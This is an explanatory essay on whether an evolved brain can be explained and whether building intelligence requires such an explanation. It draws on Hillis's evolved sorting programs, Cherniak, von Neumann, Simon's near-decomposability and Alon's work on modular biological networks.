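# Can we understand an evolved brain, and must we understand it to rebuild intelligence?

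## Two claims about evolution, brains and building minds

The human brain is a product of natural selection. No one designed it, so no plan states what each part is for. This raises the questions of whether people can explain how an evolved brain works, and whether they must do so before they can build a machine of comparable intelligence. The American computer scientist Danny Hillis answered both, drawing partly on one experiment. Hillis co-founded Thinking Machines Corporation, which made the Connection Machine, a computer with tens of thousands of processors working at once. In the late 1980s he bred programs that sort numbers. They sorted well, but when he read their instructions he could not work out why.

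He took this as a bad sign for brain science. In Web of Stories' *Recreating evolution inside a computer*, an interview recorded in October 2016, he said he was "pretty sure" that no one could explain the human brain even with a map of every neuron and connection. His second claim, from his book *The Pattern on the Stone* (1998), as quoted in Petuchowski's *A Pattern in the Stone*, is that people may be able to create an artificial intelligence "long before we understand natural intelligence". A review of the book, Times Higher Education's *Level-headed work* (1999), picked out a bolder version, that machines with minds may have to be evolved rather than designed.

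Neither claim follows from the other, and evidence for one can be worthless for the other.

### How evolutionary search works

Evolutionary search makes programs or circuits by repeated variation, testing and selection, without anyone designing the result. In his 1995 chapter *Close to the Singularity*, Hillis uses alphabetical sorting as an example. The computer in his example first writes a hundred million random sequences of instructions. It runs them all and scores each by how close it came to sorting the words. Nearly all of them fail, but one may put two words in the right order by luck and so score higher than the rest. The computer keeps the best tenth and deletes the others. It then swaps parts of the code between pairs of surviving programs to make new ones (recombination) and changes a few instructions at random (mutation). It scores the new generation and repeats the process for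 many thousands of generations.

A person supplies the score and nothing else about the solution. In Kevin Kelly's book *Out of Control*, Hillis says he wants such systems for problems that people "merely know how to state". The score has to give partial credit, because if only a perfect sorter earned points, every random program would get zero and the computer would have no basis for choosing between them. Hillis (1990), in *Co-Evolving Parasites Improve Simulated Evolution as an Optimization Procedure*, therefore scored each program by the share of test lists it sorted correctly. He kept the better half of the population each generation and mutated about one site in a thousand. Two programs with the same score were equally likely to survive, even if one was too tangled for a person to follow.

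Natural selection also works by variation, inheritance and unequal survival, but nobody writes a scoring rule for it. Organisms reproduce or fail to in changing surroundings that include other organisms. Hillis called his simulation an idealisation of certain aspects of biology and did not try to apply its lessons to living things.

Neural networks are trained differently, by gradient descent. A neural network consists of many simple units joined by connections of adjustable strength, called weights. A computer compares the network's outputs with the right answers and works out whether slightly increasing each weight would raise or lower the error. It then moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the error. In symbols, a weight w becomes w − η ∂L/∂w, where L is the error and η sets the size of the step. The computer calculates which direction is better before it changes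 a weight, whereas it makes mutations blindly and keeps or discards them afterwards.

In *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*, Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020) proved that training a network by randomly mutating its weights and selecting among the changes is equivalent, in the limit of very small mutations, to gradient descent with random noise added. In their simulations, the two methods also matched with mutations of ordinary size. What researchers learn about trained networks may therefore carry over to evolved ones, though it is less clear how far, since splicing together the code of two programs is nothing like making a small change to a weight.

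### Five things that "understanding" can mean

A shepherd who has watched a sheepdog can predict that it will circle the flock to the left at a certain whistle, without knowing what goes on inside its head. Anyone can predict a program's output perfectly by running a copy and reading off the result, yet still understand the program no better. *Scientific understanding across disciplines* (2026) sets a more demanding standard, under which scientists find a model intelligible if they can recognise its characteristic consequences without doing the exact calculation.

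Verification means establishing that a system gives right results. A farmer who wants to buy the dog will verify it by trying it on a few flocks first, which can cover only a handful of cases. A sorting network (a fixed list of comparisons, each of which swaps two items if they are in the wrong order) can be tested completely. Hillis relied on the known theorem that any network that correctly sorts every list of zeros and ones will sort every list of any kind. If a network left a larger number ahead of a smaller one, it would make the same mistake when each number above a threshold between the two was replaced with 1 and the rest with 0. For 16 items, the complete test takes 65,536 lists instead of some 21 trillion possible orderings, and the tester doesn't need to know why the network works. People routinely rely on weaker checks. Hillis pointed out that airline passengers trust a human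 pilot, although nobody can explain the pilot's brain.

An explanation of how the dog's brain turns the sight of a straying ewe into one particular run across the hill would be an account, short enough for a person to follow, of how the parts produce the behaviour. Nobody has one, and access to the parts does not guarantee one. Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, observed that researchers could inspect every weight of a network that recognises images, and compute anything they liked about it, without being able to say how it tells a cat from a dog. Explanation also comes piecemeal. *Scientific understanding across disciplines* holds that neuroscience has no fundamental theory, yet describes how scientists use models of the brain as a network to study why it keeps working after injury. A good answer to that question would not explain how the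 brain recognises faces.

The breeder also knows which parents the dog came from and how it learned its work. Someone can know a great deal about the process that made a thing while knowing little about the thing itself. Lillicrap and Kording give the example of a network that takes under a hundred lines of code to define but has millions of weights after training. They conjecture that the brain's rules of development and learning are likewise far simpler than what they produce. *Convolutional Neural Networks as a Model of the Visual System* (2020), a review, discusses describing a network in this way, by its layout, objective and learning rule. But it notes that the training images also helped to make the network, so a full description might have to include all of them.

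Even people who have the recipe may not understand the process. Stein and Raidl (2026), in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, separate ignorance of what a finished network has learned from ignorance of how its weights got there. They trace the second kind to training itself, in which small differences in the starting weights or the data can change the outcome and each adjustment affects the next. Removing these features would change how the networks learn, so they think some of the obscurity may be permanent. Watson gives a similar warning about biology. Many different sorting methods work by comparing two items and swapping them, so a person who has spotted the swaps does not yet know which method is running. Likewise, a biologist who has identified natural selection may not know the whole algorithm of evolution. Hillis wrote of his own sorting programs,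 in *Intelligence as an Emergent Behavior; or, The Songs of Eden* (1988), that he did not understand in detail how they had arisen or how they worked, although he had written the simulation that produced them.

Last, someone might know the general principles of herding, which apply to any herder, whether dog, person or drone. For example, a herder has to bring in the strays before the flock will move as one. An engineer who knew those principles could build a herding robot that has nothing in common with a dog's brain. For intelligence, the equivalent is knowing what any intelligent system must do to learn and reason. This knowledge narrows down the possible mechanisms but doesn't identify a single one. *How much neuroscience does a neuroscientist need to know?* (2026) calls the study of tasks and behaviour critical but not enough, and mentions networks that do clock arithmetic using waves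 of different frequencies, unlike the method people learn at school.

Hillis's first claim is about understanding in the sense of explanation, which is what the word means when unqualified. His second claim is that builders can do without an explanation, though in the 1988 essay he thought they would probably need to know at least some of the principles.

### Incomprehensible in practice, or in principle

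Hillis says that he examined his sorting programs and did not understand them. This is one skilled person's failure, and someone else might succeed, or Hillis might with another month. Such programs are incomprehensible in practice, meaning that no one has explained them with the effort made so far. In 2016 he went further and said that such a program "may not be understandable" at all, in the sense that no one could tell a story about it. It would then be incomprehensible in principle, meaning that no explanation a human could follow exists.

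Lillicrap and Kording illustrate the stronger idea by comparing two games. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, yet a player who follows three rules never loses. Nobody knows a compact set of rules for playing the board game Go well. Lillicrap and Kording suspect that none exists, and that any short list would omit much that matters. Brains may be as hard to summarize as Go, or harder, because so much of what people know is particular. Balloons are made of rubber or foil, children and clowns hold them, and in a famous song they are red. No general rule yields these facts, so a complete description of a brain that contains them cannot be short. They leave the outcome open. Researchers might one day explain a large trained network, prove that no one can, or find that only a future superhuman intelligence can.

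This is a serious argument, but it runs two things together. Shortness is not sufficient for an explanation. Each sorting network in Hillis's 1990 experiment was a list of between 60 and 120 comparisons, which fits on a page, and a reader can go through the whole page without seeing why the list sorts. Nor does a large store of facts rule out a short account of how a brain stores and uses them. (A librarian can explain a library without reciting the books.)

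The length of the shortest program that produces a given result is called its Kolmogorov complexity, and mathematicians have shown that no general procedure can compute it. Repeated failures to find a short description therefore don't prove that none exists. Anyone who claims that the brain is incomprehensible in principle needs an argument about brains themselves.

### Four combinations of answers

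If no one can explain the brain, it follows that no one can build a mind only if builders need an explanation first. Hillis's second claim is that they don't. All four pairs of answers to the two questions are therefore consistent, and each pair is held by someone, at least approximately.

Hillis in 2016 held that the brain is probably beyond explanation and that people could evolve an artificial intelligence anyway.

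Mark Changizi, a cognitive scientist, was also pessimistic about explaining the brain but drew the opposite conclusion. The blog post *Mark Changizi on why we're not going to build an artificial human* (2017) quotes his 2011 article about simulated circuits that evolve. The circuits' behaviour depends on incidental electrical properties of their transistors, so one level of explanation can't be cleanly separated from the next. He did not expect anyone to build an artificial human brain soon, if ever. His claim was about copying the human brain, so a person could agree with it and still expect other kinds of intelligent machines.

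Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on AI, comes closest to holding that intelligence can be explained and that we should explain it before we try to build it. His 2008 essay *Artificial Mysterious Intelligence* discusses proposals for building AI without knowing how intelligence works, such as buying a computer that matches the brain's operations per second and running the best neural network algorithms on it. He rejected the idea that intelligence is mysterious in itself. In his view, a thing is mysterious only because the investigator doesn't yet understand it, and work can change that.

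The remaining position is that people can explain the brain but need not do so before building a mind. Hillis came close to it in 1988, when he wrote that anyone hoping to shield human thought from science was likely to be disappointed, but that creating intelligence did not require a full account of the parts. Elsewhere in the 2016 Web of Stories interview, he says that what allows nature to evolve things quickly also makes them understandable. Over those decades, his view on whether the brain can be explained went back and forth while his view on building a mind hardly changed, which shows that the two questions are separate.

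### Which observations bear on which claim

The first claim depends on whether people can explain evolved systems. If researchers work out how a seemingly incomprehensible evolved program works, then evolution does not by itself make its products impossible to understand, though the brain might still be too large or too tangled. Small nervous systems are a closer test. Hillis's own example was the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has a few hundred neurons and a complete wiring diagram. In 2016, nobody could explain it to his satisfaction. If someone explained the worm well, it would no longer work as an example for his claim.

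Work on trained networks is also relevant to whether we can understand brains. Lillicrap and Kording argue that explaining an image-recognition network must be far easier than explaining a brain, because researchers have complete information about the network and can run any experiment on it. On that reasoning, failure to explain networks is bad news for brain science, while success is only mildly encouraging. But they concede that brains may have features that make them easier to explain than networks, such as strong modularity (being built of parts whose components interact strongly within each part and weakly between parts). If so, failure with networks would be weaker evidence that we can't understand brains.

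If people build an intelligent system and cannot explain how it works, the second claim is true, whether or not brain science succeeds. People could still disagree about whether the machine's abilities amount to intelligence and how many general principles its builders already knew. The lack of such a machine would be weak evidence against the claim, since the builders might just have had too little computing power.

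Brain emulation means running a detailed copy of a particular brain on a computer. It would also support the second claim if the copy worked and its makers could not explain how. The standard objection, given in a Scientific American blog post, is that neuroscientists lack the basic understanding of brains needed to decide what the simulation should include. This objection rests only on what neuroscientists do not understand now, so it is equally strong whether or not the brain can eventually be explained.

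## The case that an evolved brain may be beyond explanation

Hillis's doubts about brain science started from the sorting programs that he could not explain. He never set out his reasoning in numbered steps, but it amounts to this:

1. Evolution can produce a small program that works well and has no hierarchy of understandable parts.
2. Evolution also produced the brain, which is vastly larger than any such program.
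3. Therefore the brain may have no explanation that a person could follow.

People rely on the hierarchy to understand computers. As Hillis explains in *The Pattern on the Stone*, a person can think about one level of a computer and ignore the levels below. Someone typing a formula into a spreadsheet doesn't think about transistors. Engineers make this possible by dividing a machine into parts, specifying what each part must do, limiting how the parts affect one another, and dividing each part in the same way.

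xxleyi (2016), in *The Patterns on Stone 摘抄*, a long set of extracts from the book, copied out the passage where Hillis turns to the brain. An evolved object, he writes, does not necessarily have this kind of structure, so nobody should expect to understand an intelligence by taking it apart as if someone had designed it in levels. He then raises a worse possibility. A satisfactory description of what the brain does might be almost as complex as a description of its structure, in which case "there is no meaningful sense in which we can understand it". Hillis hedged both statements. In his 1995 chapter, Hillis had also granted that living things are hierarchical at a gross level, though with many interactions that cut across the hierarchy.

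In 2016 he also gave Web of Stories a natural example, the roundworm *C. elegans*, which doesn't require him to generalize from computer programs to animals. But the worm is a weaker case in one respect, because its wiring diagram shows which neurons connect and leaves out much of what passes between them, whereas he had complete information about the sorting programs. If people can't explain the worm from its wiring, they may just be missing data.

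He also suggested that explanation might have limits. People understand things by turning them into causes and effects, which he called a storytelling technique, and some things are too complicated to make a story. In Web of Stories' *The complexity of human intelligence*, he describes conscious reasoning as "our storytelling intelligence" and counts it as a small part of the whole. If he is right, people who study the brain are using a small part of the mind to understand the rest. This seems too pessimistic about science, though. Astronomers explain the tides with equations, without having to follow the pull of the sun and moon on every part of the ocean as a story.

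### When a description is longer than the thing

The mathematician John von Neumann had suggested something similar fifty years before Hillis's book, in his 1948 lecture *General and Logical Theory of Automata*. He started from a theorem by Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts about networks of idealised neurons, each of which fires after a fixed delay if enough of its excitatory inputs are active and none of its inhibitory ones are. They had proved that such a network can produce any behaviour that someone can describe completely and unambiguously in a finite number of words. So a mechanism could have any mental ability that someone can describe exactly.

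It is hard to describe everything that people recognise as a triangle. A triangle is three straight lines joined at their ends, but people also see triangles with curved sides, triangles with gaps in them, and triangles made only of patches of shading. Each case is easy to describe, but the list keeps growing, and triangles are a tiny part of what people can recognise as looking alike. Von Neumann thought that the connections of the visual brain might be the simplest possible definition of visual likeness, in which case the visual brain would be "the simplest description of itself".

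He went further in his 1949 lectures at the University of Illinois, published in *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata*. For a simple machine, he said, a description of what it does is shorter than its circuit diagram, but for a very complicated one the diagram is shorter. He estimated that about two billion switching units in the brain do nothing but organise what a person sees.

Hillis's sorting programs are on the simple side of this line, since "put the numbers in order" fully describes their task. But he had no explanation of how their instructions did it. If von Neumann was right, vision lacks even a short description of the task. A brain could present both of these separate obstacles.

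Von Neumann believed that logic supported him. He cited a theorem of Kurt Gödel's, admitting that he was twisting it a little, and Arthur Burks, who edited the lectures, was puzzled enough to write to Gödel about it. Alan Turing's result is on firmer ground. It shows that no machine can work out, for every possible machine, whether that machine will ever stop. But it covers all machines at once, including ones with unlimited memory, and leaves open whether someone could describe one particular finite machine briefly. Von Neumann's suggestion is therefore a conjecture, and it concerns a complete description of what the visual brain does in all conditions. An account of how the brain recognizes triangles might be short even if a catalogue of everything people see as a triangle would never end. Von Neumann did not give up on such an account. He thought the nervous system required a new kind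 of logical theory, closer to neurology than existing logic.

### A program of a billion statements

In *Undebuggability and Cognitive Science* (1988), Cherniak estimated the length of the mind's program, if the mind has one. He assumed an adult has 100,000 words and concepts, 100,000 items of general knowledge and 100,000 goals. For personal memories, he assumed that people sleep a third of the time, learn something new every waking minute for 70 years, and forget nine-tenths of it. That leaves over two million memories. Another 600,000 patterns for seeing, hearing and moving bring the total to about three million items, and he considered one to ten million a reasonable range.

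Ten million items of a hundred statements each would make a program of a billion statements. The software planned for the Strategic Defense Initiative, the American missile shield of the 1980s, was about a hundredth of that size. The computer scientist David Parnas had resigned from an advisory panel because he thought nobody could make that software trustworthy. Cherniak cited studies that found about one fault per hundred statements in properly tested software, a rate that would give the mind's program ten million faults.

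His argument rests on more than the program's length. A tester can check even an enormous computer disk bit by bit because the bits hardly affect one another, but a fault in one belief can spread to others by far too many routes to check. Cherniak also expected the program to be a kludge, a patchwork of inelegant special-purpose rules, because the designs that theorists find elegant may not run efficiently. People also reason with fast shortcuts that are sometimes wrong. A correct model of a mind must make the same mistakes, so a tester who sees an error has to decide whether it is a fault in the model or a faithful copy of a human mistake.

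He concluded that people could neither establish that they had the right program nor fully understand it. Complete understanding would remain possible in principle, but he called this "cold comfort".

This argument is strong for verification. Engineers can now prove much larger programs correct than the ones of under 500 lines that Parnas knew of, but a proof needs an exact statement of what the program should do, and nobody has one for a mind. The argument is weaker for explanation. Two-thirds of Cherniak's items are one person's memories, which an account of how memory works could leave out. Cherniak expected people to grasp the mind's general plan, and its smaller parts where these are cleanly separate. He also left open whether a simpler program, unlike the human mind, could produce the full range of intelligent behaviour. If one could, people might understand an artificial intelligence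 without understanding their own minds.

### Fitting the world without rules

Cherniak imagined a mind made of rules, however messy, but Hasson, Nastase and Goldstein (2020) suggest in *Direct Fit to Nature* that much of the brain may not contain the kind of rules people look for.

Hasson and colleagues hold that trained networks interpolate on a huge scale, adjusting millions of weights over millions of observations until they work in the real world. A driver interpolates when she estimates a car's stopping distance at one speed by averaging the recorded distances for the two nearest speeds. With hundreds of speeds recorded, she can do this without ever learning that braking distance grows roughly with the square of the speed. The networks likewise do not learn simple rules that a person could interpret. Hasson and colleagues think the brain belongs to the same family of models, and they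 compare both with evolution, which blindly fits organisms to their surroundings.

*Direct Fit to Nature* argues that people read elegant design into the results of mindless optimisation. If so, a neuroscientist who finds an elegant principle at work in the brain may be mistaken. This adds a reason, missing from Hillis's argument, to expect brains in particular to be hard to explain. Evolution shaped the brain by one blind process, and the paper claims that experience then shapes it by another.

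The proposal is more convincing for seeing and moving than for explicit reasoning. The driver's table is no use at speeds far outside its range, but a student who has learned calculus can apply it to a problem unlike any in the textbook. A network fitted in this way may also still have an orderly internal structure. Finding out whether a person could follow its workings would take experiments, not just a description of its training.

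Lillicrap and Kording conjectured that the recipe for a brain may be short, even if nobody can summarise the finished brain. *Parallel development of object recognition in newborn chicks and deep neural networks* (2024), which supports direct fit as a way of learning to see, calls direct-fit models conceptually simple. Cherniak estimated that the part of human DNA that describes the brain would fill 10,000 to 30,000 typed pages, far fewer than the mind's program would fill.

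### Whether one person could hold the answer

In *If we already understood the brain, would we even know it?* (2018), the psychologist Tal Yarkoni worries more that people wouldn't recognise an explanation of the brain than that none exists. If neuroscientists know a thousandth of everything there is to know about the brain, they could learn the rest in 200 years by increasing their knowledge by 3.5 per cent a year, which he finds easy to believe. But no individual could take it all in. Neuroscientists would keep investigating questions that their field had already answered, because none of them had the answer in a form they could understand.

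His main example is the default mode network, a set of brain regions that become more active when people in a scanner have nothing particular to do. Researchers know roughly what kinds of thinking accompany this activity, such as remembering one's past, imagining the future and worrying about the next few days, but he says most of them would deny that they know what the network does. Yarkoni thinks they are looking for a single core function that doesn't exist. The network is a real pattern that shows up when scientists compare rest with other tasks, but its causes are a great many details of cells, chemistry and connections several levels down. A full list of those details could be correct and still not feel like understanding.

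He ends with an imaginary conversation between a future AI and a neuroscientist called Dan, who wants to know what makes the AI intelligent. The AI tells him how its network grew. Dan keeps asking for the core principle, but learns that there isn't one of the kind he wants, and that he would have to hold several thousand pieces of information in mind at once to follow the real account.

Yarkoni's argument supports Hillis's conclusion if an explanation has to be short enough for a person to follow, but it also weakens Hillis's evidence. Yarkoni argues that a scientist's sense of not understanding something is a poor guide to whether the answer is available, and Hillis's evidence is his own sense that he did not understand his sorting programs. Yarkoni wants neuroscientists to continue, but with narrower questions at lower levels, where he expects answers.

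### How much of the inference survives

Hillis generalizes from one kind of evolved program to all evolved systems, from his own failure to everyone's, and from a small system to a large one.

His own remarks count against the first move. In Web of Stories' *Morphogenesis as an adaptive process*, he complains that most people who simulate evolution select among bags of genes and leave out growth and learning. In real animals, growth and learning correct many problems. If a mutation gives an animal an extra arm, the arm grows with bones, nerves and a blood supply, and a dog born with three legs learns to walk on them. But in his 1995 account of evolving a sorting program, the computer changed the instructions directly, without growth or learning. In Web of Stories' *Nature*, he adds that nature builds in modules, much as an engineer does. His sorting programs may therefore be poor guides to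 what natural selection produces. They still show that a system can pass a demanding test without being easy to follow, which is enough to support the first premise.

Inferring "nobody can" from "I cannot" is weaker, as an invented example shows. Suppose that, before Hillis looked, there was an even chance that one of his programs had an explanation a person could follow. If it had none, he was bound to fail. If it had one, he still had a three in four chance of failing, because finding it could take longer than he spent. His failure then raises the probability that no explanation exists from 50 per cent to 1/(1 + 0.75), or about 57 per cent. Failure by many people over many years would be far stronger evidence. Kevin Kelly made this inference in a single sentence of *Out of Control*, where he wrote that nobody would understand the evolved software that would one day fly Hillis's plane, although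 no such software existed.

Failing to explain a short program doesn't show that a brain is beyond explanation, because size is a poor measure of difficulty. A kidney has vastly more parts than a sorting program, yet Hillis was happy to describe its function as cleaning the blood. He also noted that no single person completely understands a complex operating system, although people wrote every line of it. They manage because different people understand different parts, and the parts affect one another in limited ways. A system becomes hopeless to understand when it is both large and hard to divide into such parts.

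The argument is best put as a claim about probability. Let N mean that no person could follow an explanation of how the brain works, and let M mean that the brain divides into parts that people can study separately. Then

P(N) = P(N | M) × P(M) + P(N | not M) × P(not M).

Cherniak's and Yarkoni's arguments make P(N | not M) high. They do much less to raise P(N | M), because if a brain divides into parts, scientists could each study one, as programmers each work on part of an operating system. The case therefore depends heavily on P(M), and Hillis's programs are only weak evidence about that. They give a reason not to assume that evolved things divide neatly, since nothing in his scoring rewarded programs that did. Real brains will divide to some degree, and probably better in some regions than in others. At most, these arguments show that evolution does not guarantee a brain that people can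 take apart and understand, and that the less a brain divides, the more likely it is that nobody could follow an explanation of it. No one can quantify that chance yet, but it is probably greater for judging whether two things look alike, where von Neumann's argument and the direct-fit argument both apply, than for a simple reflex.

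## The case that brains and intelligence can be understood

Hillis tried to explain his sorting programs, failed, and took the failure as a bad sign for brain science. Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks that people who reason like this mistake a fact about themselves for a fact about the thing they are studying. In his view, people who are confused about intelligence believe they know it is intractable, when they know only that they are confused. In *Artificial Mysterious Intelligence* he recalls a man who admired neural networks because they solve problems without anyone knowing how. Yudkowsky answered that ignorance is a state of mind, so it can't be the reason the networks work.

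### The record of science

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares add a historical argument in *Intelligence Isn't Ineffable*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Many scientists and philosophers were once vitalists, who held that physics and chemistry could never account for life. As late as 1903, the physicist Lord Kelvin wrote that biologists were returning to a "vital principle" beyond the ordinary forces. Biochemists later explained much of life without one. Scientists also explained fire and the stars, which people had once found mysterious. Yudkowsky and Soares note that many basic tools of psychology and neuroscience are only decades old. They ask the reader to imagine predicting that scientists a million years from now will know little more about intelligence than people knew in 2025, a prediction that sounds arrogant.

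This is a good reply to anyone who says "I don't understand it, so nobody ever will", but it gives less support to the claim that someone will. An explanation has to be short enough for a person to follow, so whether one exists depends partly on what people can follow. If Yarkoni is right that no one could take in the whole answer, the obstacle is human memory, and more research on neurons will not remove it. One reader of Yudkowsky's essay objected that some systems are a mass of details that a person has to master one by one. Yudkowsky replied that whether a compact insight exists is a different question from whether anyone will find it in reasonable time. That is true, but we can't answer either question from his slogan about ignorance.

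Not every claim of impossibility has failed as vitalism did. Turing's result that no general method can determine whether any given machine will ever stop has held up. But unlike Hillis, who had only an impression, Turing proved his claim.

A recent result in mathematics shows that people can settle a question without explaining the answer. The Riemann hypothesis is a conjecture from 1859 about where a certain function equals zero. In *Building brain-inspired AGI is infinitely easier than understanding the brain*, Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety, listed it among patterns nobody had explained, though he assumed that an explanation probably existed. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is a machine with roughly the range of human mental abilities.) In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, proved the hypothesis together with the company's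 model Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, and independent mathematicians confirmed it with several checking programs, according to Williams (2026) in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*. Alpöge also tried to produce a version for human readers, but he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop", and it ran past 250,000 pages, according to Romero (2026) in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*.

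This weakens the argument from history. In the past, people seldom settled a hard question about nature or numbers without gaining some idea of why the answer was true. If machines now settle such questions without giving us that understanding, past success at explaining things is a less reliable guide to the future. The Riemann hypothesis may still have an explanation, since someone may yet find a short proof.

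### One brain for handaxes and reactors

Yudkowsky and Soares's second argument is about intelligence in particular. Natural selection shaped the human brain among people who chipped stone handaxes, yet more or less the same genes now produce brains that can design nuclear reactors. A bee's brain suits it to life in a hive but not to building dams. Human brains might have been similarly specialized, with a separate region for each skill, and people might have had to grow a new region before they could build a reactor. If neuroscientists had found such regions, they would have had some reason to suspect that every ability has its own unrelated principle. They have found none, so Yudkowsky and Soares infer that evolution found some general pattern that works again and again.

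One argument that intelligence can be understood compares it with fire. An ancient observer who knew no chemistry could still have noticed that fire breaks out in many places and behaves similarly each time. Last week's winning lottery numbers have no such regularity, so there is nothing more to understand about them.

They also find regularity in individual people. Some patients with amnesia tell the same joke, word for word, on several occasions. The patient's brain must be running a process that produces the same result despite small differences in the day and the surroundings, and a scientist could hope to trace its steps. A mother can also predict her child's behaviour better than the best formal models of the brain can, so she must have learned some of the structure in that behaviour without simulating neurons.

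But the argument from breadth applies equally well to large language models, the trained networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. One such model can translate a letter, correct a program and suggest a recipe. Yet Yudkowsky and Soares concede that there may be no short, complete description of how it works, because the machinery behind a single behaviour could be scattered over a thousand places in the network. Researchers who look inside these models have made some discoveries, but *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) still calls their field "pre-paradigmatic", with little agreement on its basic concepts. So a system that is good at many things may still have no short explanation.

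Yudkowsky and Soares reply that intelligence itself need not be messy just because one mind is. Chemists understand fire, even though nobody may ever be able to say which splinter of a burning log will become the first ember to float away to the west. This is a fair reply about general principles, which would apply to any intelligent system. But Hillis's first claim was about the human brain, and much of what people want to know about it is more specific than those principles and less detailed than the history of every neuron. For example, a doctor may want to know why a patient can no longer recognise faces after a stroke.

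### Why evolution might build in parts

The case for pessimism depends heavily on whether the brain divides into parts that people can study separately. In *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962), Herbert Simon, an economist who helped found the field of AI, gave a reason to expect that it does. He imagined two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus, who make watches with 1,000 parts each and whose customers keep phoning them. Whenever Tempus puts down an unfinished watch to answer, it falls apart and he has to start again. Hora assembles ten parts into a stable unit, ten of these into a larger unit, and ten of the larger units into a watch, so when he is interrupted, he loses only the unit he is working on.

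Suppose that the chance of an interruption while adding any one part is p = 0.01. To get n parts together without an interruption, a watchmaker has to make on average

E(n) = ((1 − p)^(−n) − 1) / p

attempts at adding a part. For Tempus, n is 1,000 and the answer is about 2.3 million. For Hora, n is 10 and the answer is about 10.6. He has to do this 111 times per watch (100 small units, 10 larger ones and the watch itself), which comes to about 1,170 attempts. Tempus therefore takes about 2,000 times as long. Simon's own estimate was 4,000, because he counted only five parts' worth of work for each unit that Hora started, although a finished unit takes ten.

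Simon warned against taking the figure seriously as an estimate for biology. He argued that complex things evolve much faster if there are stable forms along the way. No one has to plan these forms, because stable combinations outlast unstable ones. He wrote that among possible complex forms, hierarchies "are the ones that have the time to evolve".

His second illustration is closer to evolutionary search. A safe has ten dials with 100 settings each. A burglar who tries combinations blindly needs about 50 billion billion attempts on average. If the safe is faulty and each dial clicks at its correct setting, he can set the dials one at a time and needs only about 500. The clicks are a form of partial credit, and they help only because each dial's correct setting doesn't depend on the other dials.

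Simon called the resulting kind of system nearly decomposable. He pictured a building with good insulation between its rooms and only thin partitions between the cubicles in each room. If the cubicles start at different temperatures, the temperatures within each room will even out in hours, while differences between rooms will take days to even out. Someone who wants to know how one room affects another can ignore the cubicles and use each room's average temperature. Simon argued that scientists can understand many complex things because they can ignore most of the interactions in this way. He granted that a structure with no repetition is its own simplest description. But he expected evolved structures to have a lot of repetition, as in proteins, which cells make in enormous variety from just twenty amino acids.

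Simon saw a weakness in his own argument. If some complex systems are not hierarchical, people may fail to notice or understand them, and the world will then look more hierarchical than it is. He also remarked that nerve cells, like telephone wires, allow strong and specific interactions over long distances. He was writing about hierarchies in general, but this makes his parable of the watchmakers harder to apply to the brain. A liver cell mostly affects its neighbours, whereas a neuron can strongly affect another at the other end of the brain. Hillis's sorting programs got credit for partial success, yet they did not end up with parts that he could recognise. So a search can proceed by small improvements and still produce something that a person can't divide into understandable parts.

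However, biologists have found a good deal of order in living cells. In *Book Review*, John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, describes a talk by a biologist who had evolved an electronic circuit on a computer and asked an engineer to work out what it did. The engineer refused, saying that nobody had designed it for humans to understand. The biologist thought all of biology was like this. Wentworth says he agreed that evolved things were probably incomprehensible until he read *An Introduction to Systems Biology*, a textbook by the biologist Uri Alon.

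Alon studied the network of proteins that switch genes on and off in the bacterium *E. coli*. His map of it has 424 nodes and 519 connections. If the connections were random, each would have a 1 in 424 chance of leading back to its own node, so there would be about 1.2 such loops. The real network has 40. It also has 42 feed-forward loops, against 1.7 expected by chance. In a feed-forward loop, one protein controls the production of a second, and both control the gene for a third. If that gene needs both proteins to switch on, a brief burst of the first has no effect because it ends before the second has built up. The loop then acts as a filter, so the cell responds only to lasting changes. Alon found many of the same patterns in networks of neurons.

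These counts show that the network isn't random, but that doesn't mean people can understand it. Tangled software isn't random either. Wentworth's better evidence is that some jobs seem to allow very few designs. Researchers used a computer to search a range of possible chemical systems for ones that could lay out an embryo's body reliably even when a cell makes too much or too little of a signal. They found working systems in only a few small parts of the range, and all of these used a similar mechanism, which Alon can explain.

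Some cell chemistry that looks wasteful also turns out to have a purpose. When the machinery that builds proteins takes hold of a molecule, it spends energy and waits before going on. Wrong molecules come loose sooner than right ones, so the wait gets rid of most of them. Without this step, perhaps one molecule in a hundred would be the wrong one. Alon compares this to how a museum curator could pick out the Picasso lovers among the visitors. The curator closes the entrance to the Picasso room, opens a one-way door out, and waits. People who don't care for Picasso leave quickly, so nearly everyone who remains is an enthusiast.

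A textbook, however, contains the mechanisms that biologists have managed to explain and leaves out the rest, so it is poor evidence about how much of biology people can understand, though still good evidence that they can understand some of it. This selection is harder to correct for in bigger systems. A bacterium's switching network has a few hundred nodes and has to handle a limited range of conditions. A brain also has to store what it has learned, and nothing in Alon's catalogue shows that a person's knowledge of balloons or tax law breaks down into a few standard circuits.

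Still, the evidence on modularity favours the view that the brain can be explained. Wentworth's follow-up essay, *Evolution of Modularity*, gives further examples. Biologists can fuse pieces of different proteins and the pieces keep working, and they can swap a bacterium's sensors to make it follow a different chemical. Researchers have also evolved networks on computers to see when modularity appears. Alon's examples, unlike Hillis's programs, come from living things, and they make it more likely that the brain has usable divisions, especially in its older and more stereotyped circuits.

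### Understanding how a brain learns

Someone might understand how a brain learns without understanding what any particular brain has learned. Simon distinguished between describing what a thing is like and describing how to make it. A circle can be described as the set of all points at the same distance from a centre, which lets a person recognise one. It can also be described by the steps for drawing it, which are to fix one arm of a compass and swing the other round. He thought DNA contained something like the second kind of description, more a recipe for an organism than a picture of one.

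Lillicrap and Kording think neuroscientists should look for what shapes a brain, and suggest studying its growth, its chemistry and the rules by which its connections change. Engineers can write down an artificial neural network's layout, measure of error and learning rule in a few equations, and change them to make new networks for other jobs. Someone who has only the finished weights can do little except run the network on the task it already performs.

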